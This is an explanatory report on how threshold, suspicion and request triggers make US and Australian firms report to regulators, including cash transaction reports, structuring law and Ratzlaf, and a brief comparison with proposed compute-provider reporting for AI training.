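# Threshold, Suspicion and Request Triggers for Reporting by Firms to Regulators

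## What are the three ways a law can make a firm report?

A reporting duty legally requires a private firm to give information to a public authority. The best-known duties apply to banks. In the United States, banks have reported large cash transactions to the government since the 1970s, and later laws also required them to report customers whose behaviour looks criminal and to search their records for investigators. Governments rely on firms for this information because firms see events, such as cash deposits, that officials learn about much later, if ever.

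Every reporting duty needs a trigger, the condition under which a firm must pass on what it knows. Under a *threshold trigger*, the firm must report every event above a fixed amount, whether or not it finds the event suspicious. Under a *suspicion trigger*, it must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect wrongdoing. Under a *request trigger*, it must keep records and produce them only when an authorised official asks. US banks are subject to all three, but the triggers differ in four ways that affect how well they work: who decides that a report is due, who holds the data until then, what the regulator receives, and which kind of error each makes more likely.

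### One shop under three triggers

Suppose a shop deposits $12,000 in cash at its American bank on a Monday. The bank must report the deposit because *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), covers each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or transfer of more than $10,000 in currency. The eCFR's *Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days to file this currency transaction report (CTR), which goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

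The bank doesn't have to judge whether the shop's deposit is suspicious, because the rules already set the threshold at $10,000. FinCEN learns only who the customer is, how much cash was involved and on what day. The money is most likely a weekend's takings. Threshold triggers therefore tend to have low precision, which is the share of reports that concern real wrongdoing. US rules reduce this problem a little by letting banks exempt many established businesses, as Freis (2012) recounted in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr* when he was FinCEN's director. In this example, the bank has not exempted the shop.

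On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the shop deposits $9,000 each day. The total is $27,000, more than twice Monday's amount, but the bank files no CTR. Banks do add up a customer's separate cash transactions before comparing them with the threshold, a step known as aggregation, but FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act* describes the $10,000 as a daily total. The same three deposits made on one day would have triggered a report, so a customer who knows the threshold can avoid one by spreading deposits over several days. Congress outlawed structuring, the splitting of a transaction to avoid a report, in 1986. But the offence depends on the customer's purpose, which the dollar amounts alone cannot establish.

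The suspicion trigger exists for cases like this. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, among other grounds, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules. Each of the three deposits is large enough, so the bank's staff must decide whether they have reason to suspect evasion, and their answer can differ for the same $27,000. If the shop has banked about $9,000 on weekdays for two years, they have a reasonable explanation and no duty to file. If it used to bank $3,000 a day, and its owner asked the teller on Monday what the form was for, evasion is much harder to rule out.

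If the bank suspects the shop, it has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file a report, and it may not tell the shop. The report gives FinCEN more than a CTR does, because it describes what the bank saw and found odd. The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and hand them over when an authorised agency asks, so the suspicion trigger includes a small request trigger.

A bank may fail to report because it did not look hard enough, since monitoring costs money. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a lawyers' summary of orders that FinCEN and two other federal agencies announced that October, puts the penalties at more than $1.21 billion. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, and that a 2021 adjustment of its monitoring system, which on balance lowered its risk weights, was aimed at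 "case load reduction". One bank's record cannot establish how common this is, but any bank that pays for its own monitoring has the same incentive. Penalties on that scale also encourage defensive filing, in which a bank reports to avoid punishment for not reporting, without believing that the report is useful. The regulation protects a bank from liability to its customer for filing, so a needless SAR takes little beyond staff time.

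Some months later, a detective in a money-laundering case finds the shop's name. The detective's agency can use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the clearest request trigger in US bank reporting. The eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* requires the agency to certify in writing that the shop is engaged in money laundering or terrorist activity, or is reasonably suspected of it based on credible evidence. FinCEN may then require any financial institution to search its records for the name. FinCEN (2025) says it notifies banks every two weeks that new names are available on a secure portal. Banks have two weeks to respond, and a bank that finds nothing does not reply.

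The shop's bank finds a match and returns the shop's name, its account number and the identifying details on file, but not its deposit records. FinCEN calls the result "lead information only", and the detective still needs a subpoena or another legal instrument to see the account statements.

Unlike either report, the search can find a second account at a bank across town that the shop's own bank knew nothing about. Unless the request specifies otherwise, banks look for current accounts, accounts from the past twelve months and certain transactions from the past six months, so an account that the shop closed fourteen months ago would not appear. The bank ordinarily does not have to report what the shop does next. The main limit is that somebody has to suspect the shop first. Without the detective or a SAR, the record of three $9,000 deposits would have stayed at the bank until the bank disposed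 of it.

Section 314(a) is a narrow version of the request trigger. A legislature could let officials ask on weaker grounds, or demand full records at once. That would give the regulator more information in each answer, but someone would still have to know whom to ask about.

### Where the US triggers came from

The Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act of 1970 and its amendments are known as the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the Act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them, and maintain a paper trail. The threshold trigger dates from this Act, as does the record-keeping on which any later request depends.

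Bank customers, a large bank, a trade association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. In 1976, the Court held in *Miller* that customers have no constitutional privacy right in the records their bank keeps about them. Freis noted the irony that this government victory was the main reason Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978 to limit federal access to those records.

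Before 1996, banks that suspected a crime sent several copies of a Criminal Referral Form to their regulators and to law enforcement agencies, or ticked a box marked "suspicious" on a CTR. Investigators struggled to match the copies. Congress ordered a change in 1992, and on 1 April 1996 a FinCEN rule took effect that gave banks a single form, the SAR, and one place to send it. The Treasury hoped to move from millions of mechanical reports to "the judicious reporting of relatively fewer, but more significant, suspicious transactions". On Freis's figures for 2003 to 2011, firms filed about 1.1 million SARs a year and about 14 million CTRs. The SARs were fewer, as the Treasury had hoped, but they added to the CTRs instead of replacing them.

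Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Section 314(a) directed the Treasury to write rules under which law enforcement agencies and financial institutions would share information about suspected terrorists and money launderers. The Treasury proposed a rule in March 2002 and issued the final version that September (FinCEN, 2005). By late November the agencies had suspended new requests for information, and FinCEN (2003) announced that they would resume the following February.

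Officials can change reporting thresholds. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order, reissued in the autumn of 2026 and in force until 1 March 2027, that requires money transmitters, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards. A $9,000 cash transaction at one of these businesses produces a report, while a $9,000 cash deposit at a bank next door does not. In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

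### From the firm to the investigator

FinCEN handles reports under all three US triggers. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady set it up in 1990, when law enforcement agencies held separate, unlinked databases, and the PATRIOT Act made it a bureau in its own right. FinCEN stores firms' reports in a central database, which investigators with access search for the people they are interested in. By 2012, Freis said, more than 12,000 people across federal, state and local government used the information. FinCEN's systems also flag cases in which two agencies are researching the same subject, and in 2011 the bureau used these flags to put agencies in touch with each other over 1,000 times.

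FinCEN had 303 employees that year, or one for roughly every 50,000 reports at the yearly averages above, so its staff could not have read every report on arrival. Teams of investigators in some regions reviewed SARs regularly, but most reports were read only if somebody searched for a name they already had. The detective in the example would find Monday's CTR this way, and the SAR if the bank had filed one. The triggers therefore differ less in practice than on paper. A threshold report reaches the government automatically but often goes unused until an official looks for it. The law's main effect is that the official can search a government database instead of having to ask the bank.

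A central store of unproven suspicions about named people is an attractive target for intruders. Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN confirmed unauthorised access to some of its systems, but did not disclose which ones or whether the intruders saw or took any data. Records held separately by thousands of banks take more effort for an intruder to collect, but also for an investigator.

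FinCEN and its counterparts in other countries are called financial intelligence units. A few of them met in Brussels in 1995 and formed the Egmont Group to exchange information. The group had 15 members that year and 127 by 2011. Its definition of a financial intelligence unit covers all three triggers. The unit receives disclosures about suspected proceeds of crime, receives disclosures required by national law (including reports above a fixed amount), and requests disclosures "as permitted". The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, adopted the definition in 2003. In 2012 it added that a unit should be able to obtain further information from the firms that report to it, so the international standard now combines reports with requests.

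### Why AI rules borrow from banks

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, on specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Training runs on a computing cluster, a large group of chips connected fast enough to share one job. Most developers find it impractical to build and maintain their own clusters, so they use a compute provider, a firm that rents out chips for training and running AI models. Most compute providers are cloud companies.

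Compute providers, much like banks, stand between customers and activities that concern the state. Egan and Heim (2023) based their proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on this similarity. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a firm verifies a customer's identity and ownership before serving it, come from banking, and in 2023 no US cloud company had a duty to make them. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations, then compare the total with a threshold much as a bank does with a sum of cash. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since put training-compute thresholds into AI laws.

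Egan and Heim proposed a mixed scheme. A compute threshold would determine which customers the scheme covers, and providers would keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write the profile, so it would make much of the judgement that a SAR leaves to the firm. Banks have applied the same $10,000 threshold for cash for half a century, but a compute threshold would need regular revision to keep catching the same kind of model. Egan and Heim allow for this, since training methods keep getting more efficient and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

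For banks and compute providers alike, the triggers compare as follows.

| | Threshold trigger | Suspicion trigger | Request trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a report is due? | The legislator, or an agency with delegated power, by fixing an amount in advance | The firm, case by case | An authorised official, case by case |
| Who holds the data until then? | The firm, briefly (up to 15 days for US cash reports) | The firm, for as long as it suspects nothing | The firm, possibly until it deletes them |
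| What does the regulator receive? | A standard record of every event above the amount | The firm's description of the events it picked out | Answers about the people or firms that the official named |
| Which error does it invite? | A flood of reports on harmless events, and nothing on events that stay below the amount | Silence where the firm does not look, and defensive filing where it fears a penalty | Nothing on anyone whom officials have not yet thought to ask about |

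## How do automatic threshold reports work, and who uses them?

The shop's $12,000 deposit passed the threshold by itself, but a bank has more to do when the cash arrives in parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The report also contains the best evidence on what happens to a CTR after a bank files it.

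### Adding up the cash

The bank first works out whether a customer's cash for the day passes $10,000. Software often adds up the customer's transactions at every branch and cash machine and alerts staff when the total is high enough. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totalled separately. If a shop pays in $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must report $11,000. If the shop pays in $6,000 and takes out $5,000, the bank has nothing to report.

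The bank must add up cash by the person making the transaction as well as by the person who owns the money. Suppose the shop's cashier deposits $6,000 for the shop and, on the same day, $5,000 for her brother's café. Her $11,000 total is over the threshold, although neither business's deposit is, so the bank must file if it knows that she made both deposits. The Treasury added these aggregation rules in 1987 to counter structuring.

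When someone deposits $6,000 in cash, the bank doesn't know whether a later deposit will take the total over the $10,000 reporting threshold. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed therefore record the details of everyone who brings in cash. Others start at $500, and three large banks don't ask until a transaction passes $10,000. So a fixed threshold limits what firms report to the government, but many still collect personal data far below it.

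If the total exceeds the threshold, staff check the identity of the person at the counter, collect details of that person and of the money's owner, and file the form electronically. The form has 57 fields. Names, addresses and identification numbers are required. FinCEN treats gender, occupation and industry code as optional but expects banks to fill them in if they know them. From 2019 to 2023, 77% of forms included a gender, although GAO estimated that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use that field.

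Banks may exempt other banks, government bodies and companies listed on the main stock exchanges from CTRs. About 6,000 companies are listed on the two main exchanges, whereas CTRs for fiscal year 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Banks may also exempt some unlisted businesses, but only if no more than half of the business's revenue comes from activities on a FinCEN list, such as lottery sales and money transfers. To exempt a shop that sells lottery tickets and wires money, the bank has to find out how much revenue these services bring in, file an exemption form and review the decision every year. Reporting the shop's cash is often cheaper and safer, and large and regional banks generally told GAO that they use few exemptions for this reason. Smaller banks said that many of their customers don't qualify.

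### How many reports this produces

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest counts. The US fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | CTRs | SARs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

Firms filed 12.9 million CTRs in 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may explain part of the growth since then. The Treasury, not the 1970 Act, set the threshold at $10,000 in a regulation completed in 1972, and has never adjusted it. The equivalent amount in 2023 was about $72,880.

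GAO counted how many of the CTRs that firms filed would still have been required if the threshold had risen with inflation. The number would have fallen by at least 90% in every year from 2014 to 2023, leaving about two million reports at most for 2023. A threshold of only $20,000 would have removed 65% of the 2023 reports, so about two-thirds of CTRs concern sums between $10,000 and $20,000. GAO could not account for customers who would have handled their cash differently under another threshold, but this would hardly change the scale of the result.

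### Who looks at them

GAO examined the 167 million CTRs that firms filed from 2014 to 2023. It combined these with access records from FinCEN's search portal and from agencies that download the data into their own systems. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied.

Agencies had accessed about 5.4% of the ten years' CTRs through the portal. GAO could also count access through the agencies' own systems only for 2023, and it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the whole stock that year. The share accessed rises a little as reports age, reaching 7.6% for the 2014 reports after nine years.

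These records are a rough measure of use. A system may log a CTR as accessed because an investigator loaded a page that happened to include it, and one portal session can download 5,000 reports that nobody reads. An investigator can also read the main details in a list of search results without the log recording it. In 2023, agencies accessed 52% of CTRs that listed more than 50 parties, against 2.3% of all CTRs, probably because a form with more names matches more searches. Some officials told GAO that such reports are hard to interpret and produce false matches. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to change the finding that agencies do not use most CTRs.

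A CTR found by searching for a name can show the investigator an account they did not know about. About three-quarters of agencies considered the account information very important. CTRs seldom start a case. One exception is IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the detective branch of the federal tax agency, which counts such cases and opened about 35 a year from CTRs between 2020 and 2022. In fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's review, 11.7% of the branch's new investigations began with a report from a firm, and CTRs accounted for 9.2% of those, or about 1% of all its new investigations.

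FinCEN's review also lists about 18,300 CTRs on the subjects of five FBI programmes in the same year, fewer than one in every thousand that firms filed. A shop that deposits its takings can therefore expect that no investigator will ever look at the report. The Treasury has to decide whether the few reports that investigators use justify collecting all the others, and whether a higher threshold would still capture the useful ones.

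### The argument over raising the threshold

Banks want a higher threshold mainly because of the cost of filing. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's totals that each costs about $3.40. Three bank and credit union representatives found FinCEN's estimates reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81 per report because managers and compliance staff check the forms before filing. At 21.5 million reports a year, these estimates imply a total cost of about $73 million to $1.7 billion.

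Politicians often cite a much larger sum. Two senior House Republicans, French Hill and Warren Davidson, wrote to FinCEN in June 2026 asking for higher thresholds. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the letter, gives their estimate that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs $59 billion a year. That figure covers every duty under the Act. Even at $81 each, CTRs would make up less than 3% of it, so it is of little use for judging the cash threshold.

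The other main arguments are that the reports are little used and that they threaten privacy. The American Bankers Association, which wants a threshold of at least $30,000, says banks file one CTR for every 16 Americans. Privacy groups told GAO that a report on a lawful transaction isn't evidence of anything, and that millions of these reports form a database that could be used for surveillance. Some people avoid banks altogether because of the reporting.

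Law enforcement agencies reply that nobody can tell in advance which report an investigator will need. A CTR can become useful years later if its subject comes under suspicion, and it can identify the person who carried the cash, which the bank's own records may not. A set of CTRs can also reveal a pattern, and tax investigators told GAO that they use them to find retailers who declare less cash than they bank. An estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their work. But these agencies don't pay for the reports, and 52% thought a lower threshold would help them.

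The IRS found that in 66.8% of the investigations its Criminal Investigation division opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a currency transaction report (CTR) on file. In nearly half of all the investigations, the main subject had a CTR for less than $20,000. This is weaker evidence that small reports are useful than it looks, since most CTRs are for less than $20,000 and anyone who handles much cash will have some. It does show that a higher threshold would remove records of people the agency ends up investigating.

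GAO also asked what agencies would have done without CTRs. An estimated 90% could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Only 25% said the same of section 314(a) requests, which suggests that investigators find it much more convenient to search reports already in the database than to ask every bank. But firms file SARs only when they suspect someone. Officials also pointed out that the CTR threshold leads to SARs, because people who try to stay below it look suspicious.

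GAO's data show that a higher threshold would eliminate some reports that investigators use. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4% of the stored CTRs above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below, so the amount is a poor guide to which reports investigators want. Because small CTRs are so numerous, agencies accessed more reports of $20,000 or less than reports above that amount. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would cut firms' CTR filings by 65%, but investigators would lose more than half of the CTRs they now open.

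The kind of firm that files a report is a better guide to whether agencies will use it. Agencies accessed 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. They also accessed reports on grocers, restaurants and petrol stations less often than average. Wider exemptions for established shops would therefore probably lose fewer useful reports than a higher threshold that removed the same number overall. Officials from three federal agencies, including IRS-CI, told GAO that they favoured such exemptions, although IRS-CI opposed raising the threshold.

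### A lower threshold at the border

In March 2025 FinCEN sharply lowered the cash transaction reporting threshold for money services businesses near the Mexican border, in order to trace drug cartels' money. It did so through a geographic targeting order, which the Bank Secrecy Act lets it use to impose extra reporting on businesses in a chosen area. These orders last up to 180 days and are renewable, and FinCEN has since issued three further versions of this one.

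| Order issued | Smallest cash transaction to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Just over $200 | 30 ZIP codes in seven counties of California and Texas |
| September 2025 | $1,000 | Two more counties |
| March 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of 14 counties in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas |
| September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of eight counties in New Mexico and Texas |

FinCEN's yearly totals don't separate the border reports from other CTRs. The total rose by a million in fiscal year 2025, but the $200 order applied for only part of that year, courts blocked it for some firms, and the total had changed by several hundred thousand in earlier years without any such order. The best figures on individual firms come from their lawsuits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, one business in a Texas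 case said it had filed roughly 1,600 reports in a month, compared with 123 in the whole previous year. At FinCEN's figure of eight minutes each, 1,600 reports take more than 210 hours, more than a month's work for one full-time employee.

The California case concerned Novedades y Servicios, a family business in San Diego whose customers mostly have no bank account and come to cash pay cheques and wire money to relatives. According to the owner's account in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order*, the $200 threshold covered about 99% of the firm's monthly transactions, and the paperwork would have taken an extra 14 to 17 hours a day. She said she lost 50% to 60% of her customers in the one week that the order applied to her. The owners had an interest in high figures, but it is not surprising that the order would add paperwork and drive customers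 away, since a $200 threshold means reporting nearly every ordinary customer of such a shop.

Federal judges in both states blocked the order. The Texas judge thought it was probably arbitrary, partly because FinCEN had not addressed the obvious workaround of using a business in a ZIP code that the order left out. The government appealed in both states. *Ninth Circuit Affirms Injunction Against FinCEN Border GTO*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, describes how a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on 13 July 2026. The Act lets FinCEN change reporting duties either by regulation, after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, or by order. The panel held that a duty on every money services business in an area of more than a million people was likely a rule, whatever FinCEN called it, so FinCEN should have invited comments first. It also found that FinCEN had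 failed to consider compliance costs.

The panel split two to one. The majority did not decide whether the order was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and it did not hold that $200 is too low. FinCEN could still try to lower the threshold through the ordinary procedure, though it would have to weigh the cost to firms.

The Texas appeals went to the Fifth Circuit, which heard argument in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported one judge's remark that there were ZIP codes "five minutes away that are not picked". The government's appeal was still pending on 1 September 2026, according to *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) by the advocacy group Papers, Please!. The next day FinCEN renewed the order without California and Arizona, which are both in the Ninth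 Circuit. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) also exempts any business protected by a court injunction. It encourages firms to file voluntary SARs on customers who seem to be avoiding the $1,000 threshold, so the lower threshold creates a new kind of suspicious behaviour to report.

The border orders tested a lower threshold, but they provided much better evidence of its burden than of its benefit. When FinCEN announced the expanded version in March 2026, it predicted that the reports would help investigators develop leads and advance prosecutions, but it did not cite a case in which the earlier reports had done so. The orders were also a poor test because they covered only a limited area. Customers could avoid the rule by going to a business outside it, so a shortage of useful reports would not prove that small transactions are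 uninformative, and businesses would presumably have lost fewer customers under a national rule.

### Australia reports transfers of any size

Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 requires banks and other covered firms to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit. This threshold is somewhat lower than the CTR's because an Australian dollar is worth less than an American one. The Act also requires firms to report instructions to send money into or out of the country, whatever the amount.

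With a threshold of zero, a customer cannot avoid a report by splitting a transfer or switching to another firm. The firm also has less to collect, because an instruction to send money abroad already identifies the sender, the recipient and the sum. The disadvantage is that the state receives records of a great many harmless payments, including the family remittances that make up much of a business like Novedades.

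US banks keep records of larger transfers and produce them on request, but they have no general duty to report each one. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold above which firms must collect identifying information on cross-border transactions and send it with the payment. It withdrew the plan in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

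Some American banks might nevertheless prefer something like the Australian approach for cash. When GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to CTRs would reduce their burden most, seven chose relying on SARs alone and six chose sending FinCEN data on every cash transaction, with no form to complete. Much of the cost of a CTR comes from checking identities, adding transactions together and reviewing the form, so reporting every transaction can take less work if a computer sends all the data. It would also make the privacy objection much stronger.

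### Where reform stands

A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to review the CTR threshold and report by January 2022, but the Treasury missed the deadline. In December 2024, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs by raising the threshold or widening exemptions, and FinCEN agreed. A House bill from March 2025 would raise the thresholds and then adjust them for inflation every five years, according to Congress.wiki.

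FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the thresholds for both CTRs and SARs. But FinCEN's existing proposal for a rule on banks' anti-laundering programmes does not change either threshold, according to Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. On 15 September, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that higher thresholds might come with "credit" for how long a bank has known its customer. Hill complained at the same hearing that the Treasury's report to Congress was still overdue.

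A threshold that depended on how long a customer had been with the bank would work much like a wider exemption. A shop that had banked in the same place for twenty years could deposit $12,000 in weekend takings without a report, while a new customer depositing the same amount would still trigger one. This would spare small banks many reports on customers they know well. It would also give launderers a reason to buy an old business instead of opening a new one, and make the rule harder to apply where a cashier deposits money for several owners.

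PYMNTS reported that Bessent gave neither amounts nor a timetable. As of that hearing, no rule had followed, and the 1972 cash threshold still applied. Because a regulation sets the threshold, the Treasury can change it without a new Act of Congress, but it would ordinarily have to publish a proposal and invite comments first.

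## How do people avoid a reporting threshold, and what has outlawing it achieved?

The $10,000 threshold is public, so people who want to avoid a CTR know how much cash will trigger one. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes the trade-off a money launderer faces. One large deposit carries a high risk of detection. Many tiny deposits are safer, but each requires another trip to a bank or another helper, known as a "smurf". Deposits just under the threshold limit both the risk and the effort, provided the launderer knows where the threshold is. The same reasoning appeals to people who have nothing to launder but dislike forms or tax inspectors.

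### Splitting $27,000

The shop's three daily deposits of $9,000 caused no CTR, but other ways of banking the same $27,000 lead to other results.

| How the $27,000 reaches the bank | CTR? | SAR? | Structuring, if the aim is to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $27,000 | Yes | Only if something else looks wrong | No |
| Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on one day | Yes, because the bank adds them up | Possible | Yes |
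| Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on three days | No | Possible | Yes |
| Three deposits of $9,000 at three banks on one day | No | Unlikely, because each bank sees one deposit | Yes |

Banks add up each customer's cash over a day, which catches same-day splitting at one bank, and a longer period would catch some of the rest. A customer can deposit exactly $10,000 in cash every working day, or about $2.5 million a year, without a currency transaction report (CTR), because banks must report only totals above $10,000. If banks added up a week's cash instead, the most a customer could deposit unreported would be about $520,000 a year. But banks would then have to file a report every week on any shop that deposits more than $2,000 a day in cash over a five-day week, and agencies already leave most CTRs unopened.

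The suspicion trigger covers part of the gap without a longer window. Banks are good at spotting a run of deposits just under the threshold, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper. Screening software detects the size and frequency of deposits across branches so easily that the resulting SARs are considered something of a nuisance.

Neither the threshold nor the suspicion trigger works well against a customer who splits cash between three banks. Each bank counts only the cash paid in to it, and a single $9,000 deposit doesn't look suspicious.

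The legal definition of structuring covers much more than any one bank can see. Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* quotes the regulation, under which transactions can count as structuring even if they don't exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. A customer who splits transactions among three banks therefore commits the same offence as one who splits them at a single bank, but is much less likely to be noticed.

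### How splitting became a crime

In the Bank Secrecy Act's early years, many banks neglected to file CTRs. That changed after February 1985, when the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks and paid a $500,000 fine. As banks filed more reliably, their customers had more reason to split deposits, and no law clearly prohibited it.

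Prosecutors fell back on a general federal law against concealing facts from the government. In 1983 one appeals court let them use it against a man accused of hiding about $185,200 by buying some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000 and some in false names. In 1985 and 1986 courts ruled against the government in three other decisions, finding that the law did not require customers to avoid splitting, or that it covered only some kinds of splitting. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this a loophole.

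Congress outlawed structuring with section 5324 of title 31, which makes it illegal to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The offence dates from 27 October 1986, according to the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, and applied to transactions from late January 1987. The PATRIOT Act widened it in 2001, which some writing on compute thresholds mistakenly gives as the year it was created. One addition covers evasion of special orders such as the border orders. A customer in the Texas zone who splits an $1,800 cash transfer into two of $900 to stay under the $1,000 threshold therefore commits the same offence as one who splits $18,000 at a bank.

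Section 5324 at first had no penalty of its own and relied on another section, which punished anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. A court case that arose from a gambler's debt settled what "willfully" required.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, and lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. The banks told him they had to report large cash transactions too. He then bought cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque apiece, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled.

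A jury convicted Ratzlaf after the judge told it that the government had to prove he knew of the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it, but not that he knew splitting transactions was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the statute's text. Section 5324 already required that a defendant intend to evade reports, so the word "willfully" had to require something more, and lower courts had read the same word in neighbouring sections to mean a knowing breach of a legal duty. She concluded that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was a crime.

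The government replied that ordinary people don't split cash deposits innocently, but Ginsburg thought they might. She gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a bank report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Customers also had less warning of the ban than of the threshold. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers that structuring was illegal, but it withdrew the proposal the next year.

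Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters in Ratzlaf v. United States, argued that ignorance of the law is rarely a defence and that a person who deliberately deprives the government of a report already acts willfully. He also thought the majority's test would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, because few defendants leave evidence of what they know about the criminal law.

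Blackmun soon turned out to be partly right. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, agents had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Large numbers of people already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress responded within the year, and since 23 September 1994 section 5324 has had its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". In *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, Williams argues that the decision still matters for other financial offences that keep the word.

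Since then the government has had to prove that the accused split the cash, knew that banks report sums above $10,000, and intended to avoid that report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or forms part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The money can be lawful, so Congress's change left Ginsburg's business owner open to prosecution. Two decades later the IRS was seizing the bank accounts of people much like her.

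### Whose money the IRS took

The IRS mostly used civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property connected with an offence without having to convict the owner. A judge issues a seizure warrant if there is probable cause that the owner structured the money. If the owner contests the seizure, the government must show that structuring more likely than not occurred.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined these cases in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Its auditors reviewed 301 investigations drawn at random from 431 in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets civilly, mainly for structuring.

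| What the files showed | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or linked to other illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful money, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Lawful money, with no other violation found | 231 |
| Too little information to tell | 23 |

The money was lawful in 252 (91%) of the 278 cases with a traceable source. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases in which the auditors found no crime except the alleged structuring.

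The 91% figure doesn't show that nine in ten people who structure are harmless, because the auditors sampled only cases in which structuring was the main ground for the seizure. An agent with evidence of drug dealing could have used a more serious one. Investigators also may not have looked hard for other violations. Only five of the 301 files had any evidence of a civil tax examination, though 39 owners admitted in interviews that they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government. Some of the 231 may have been hiding income, but the government took their money without establishing that they were.

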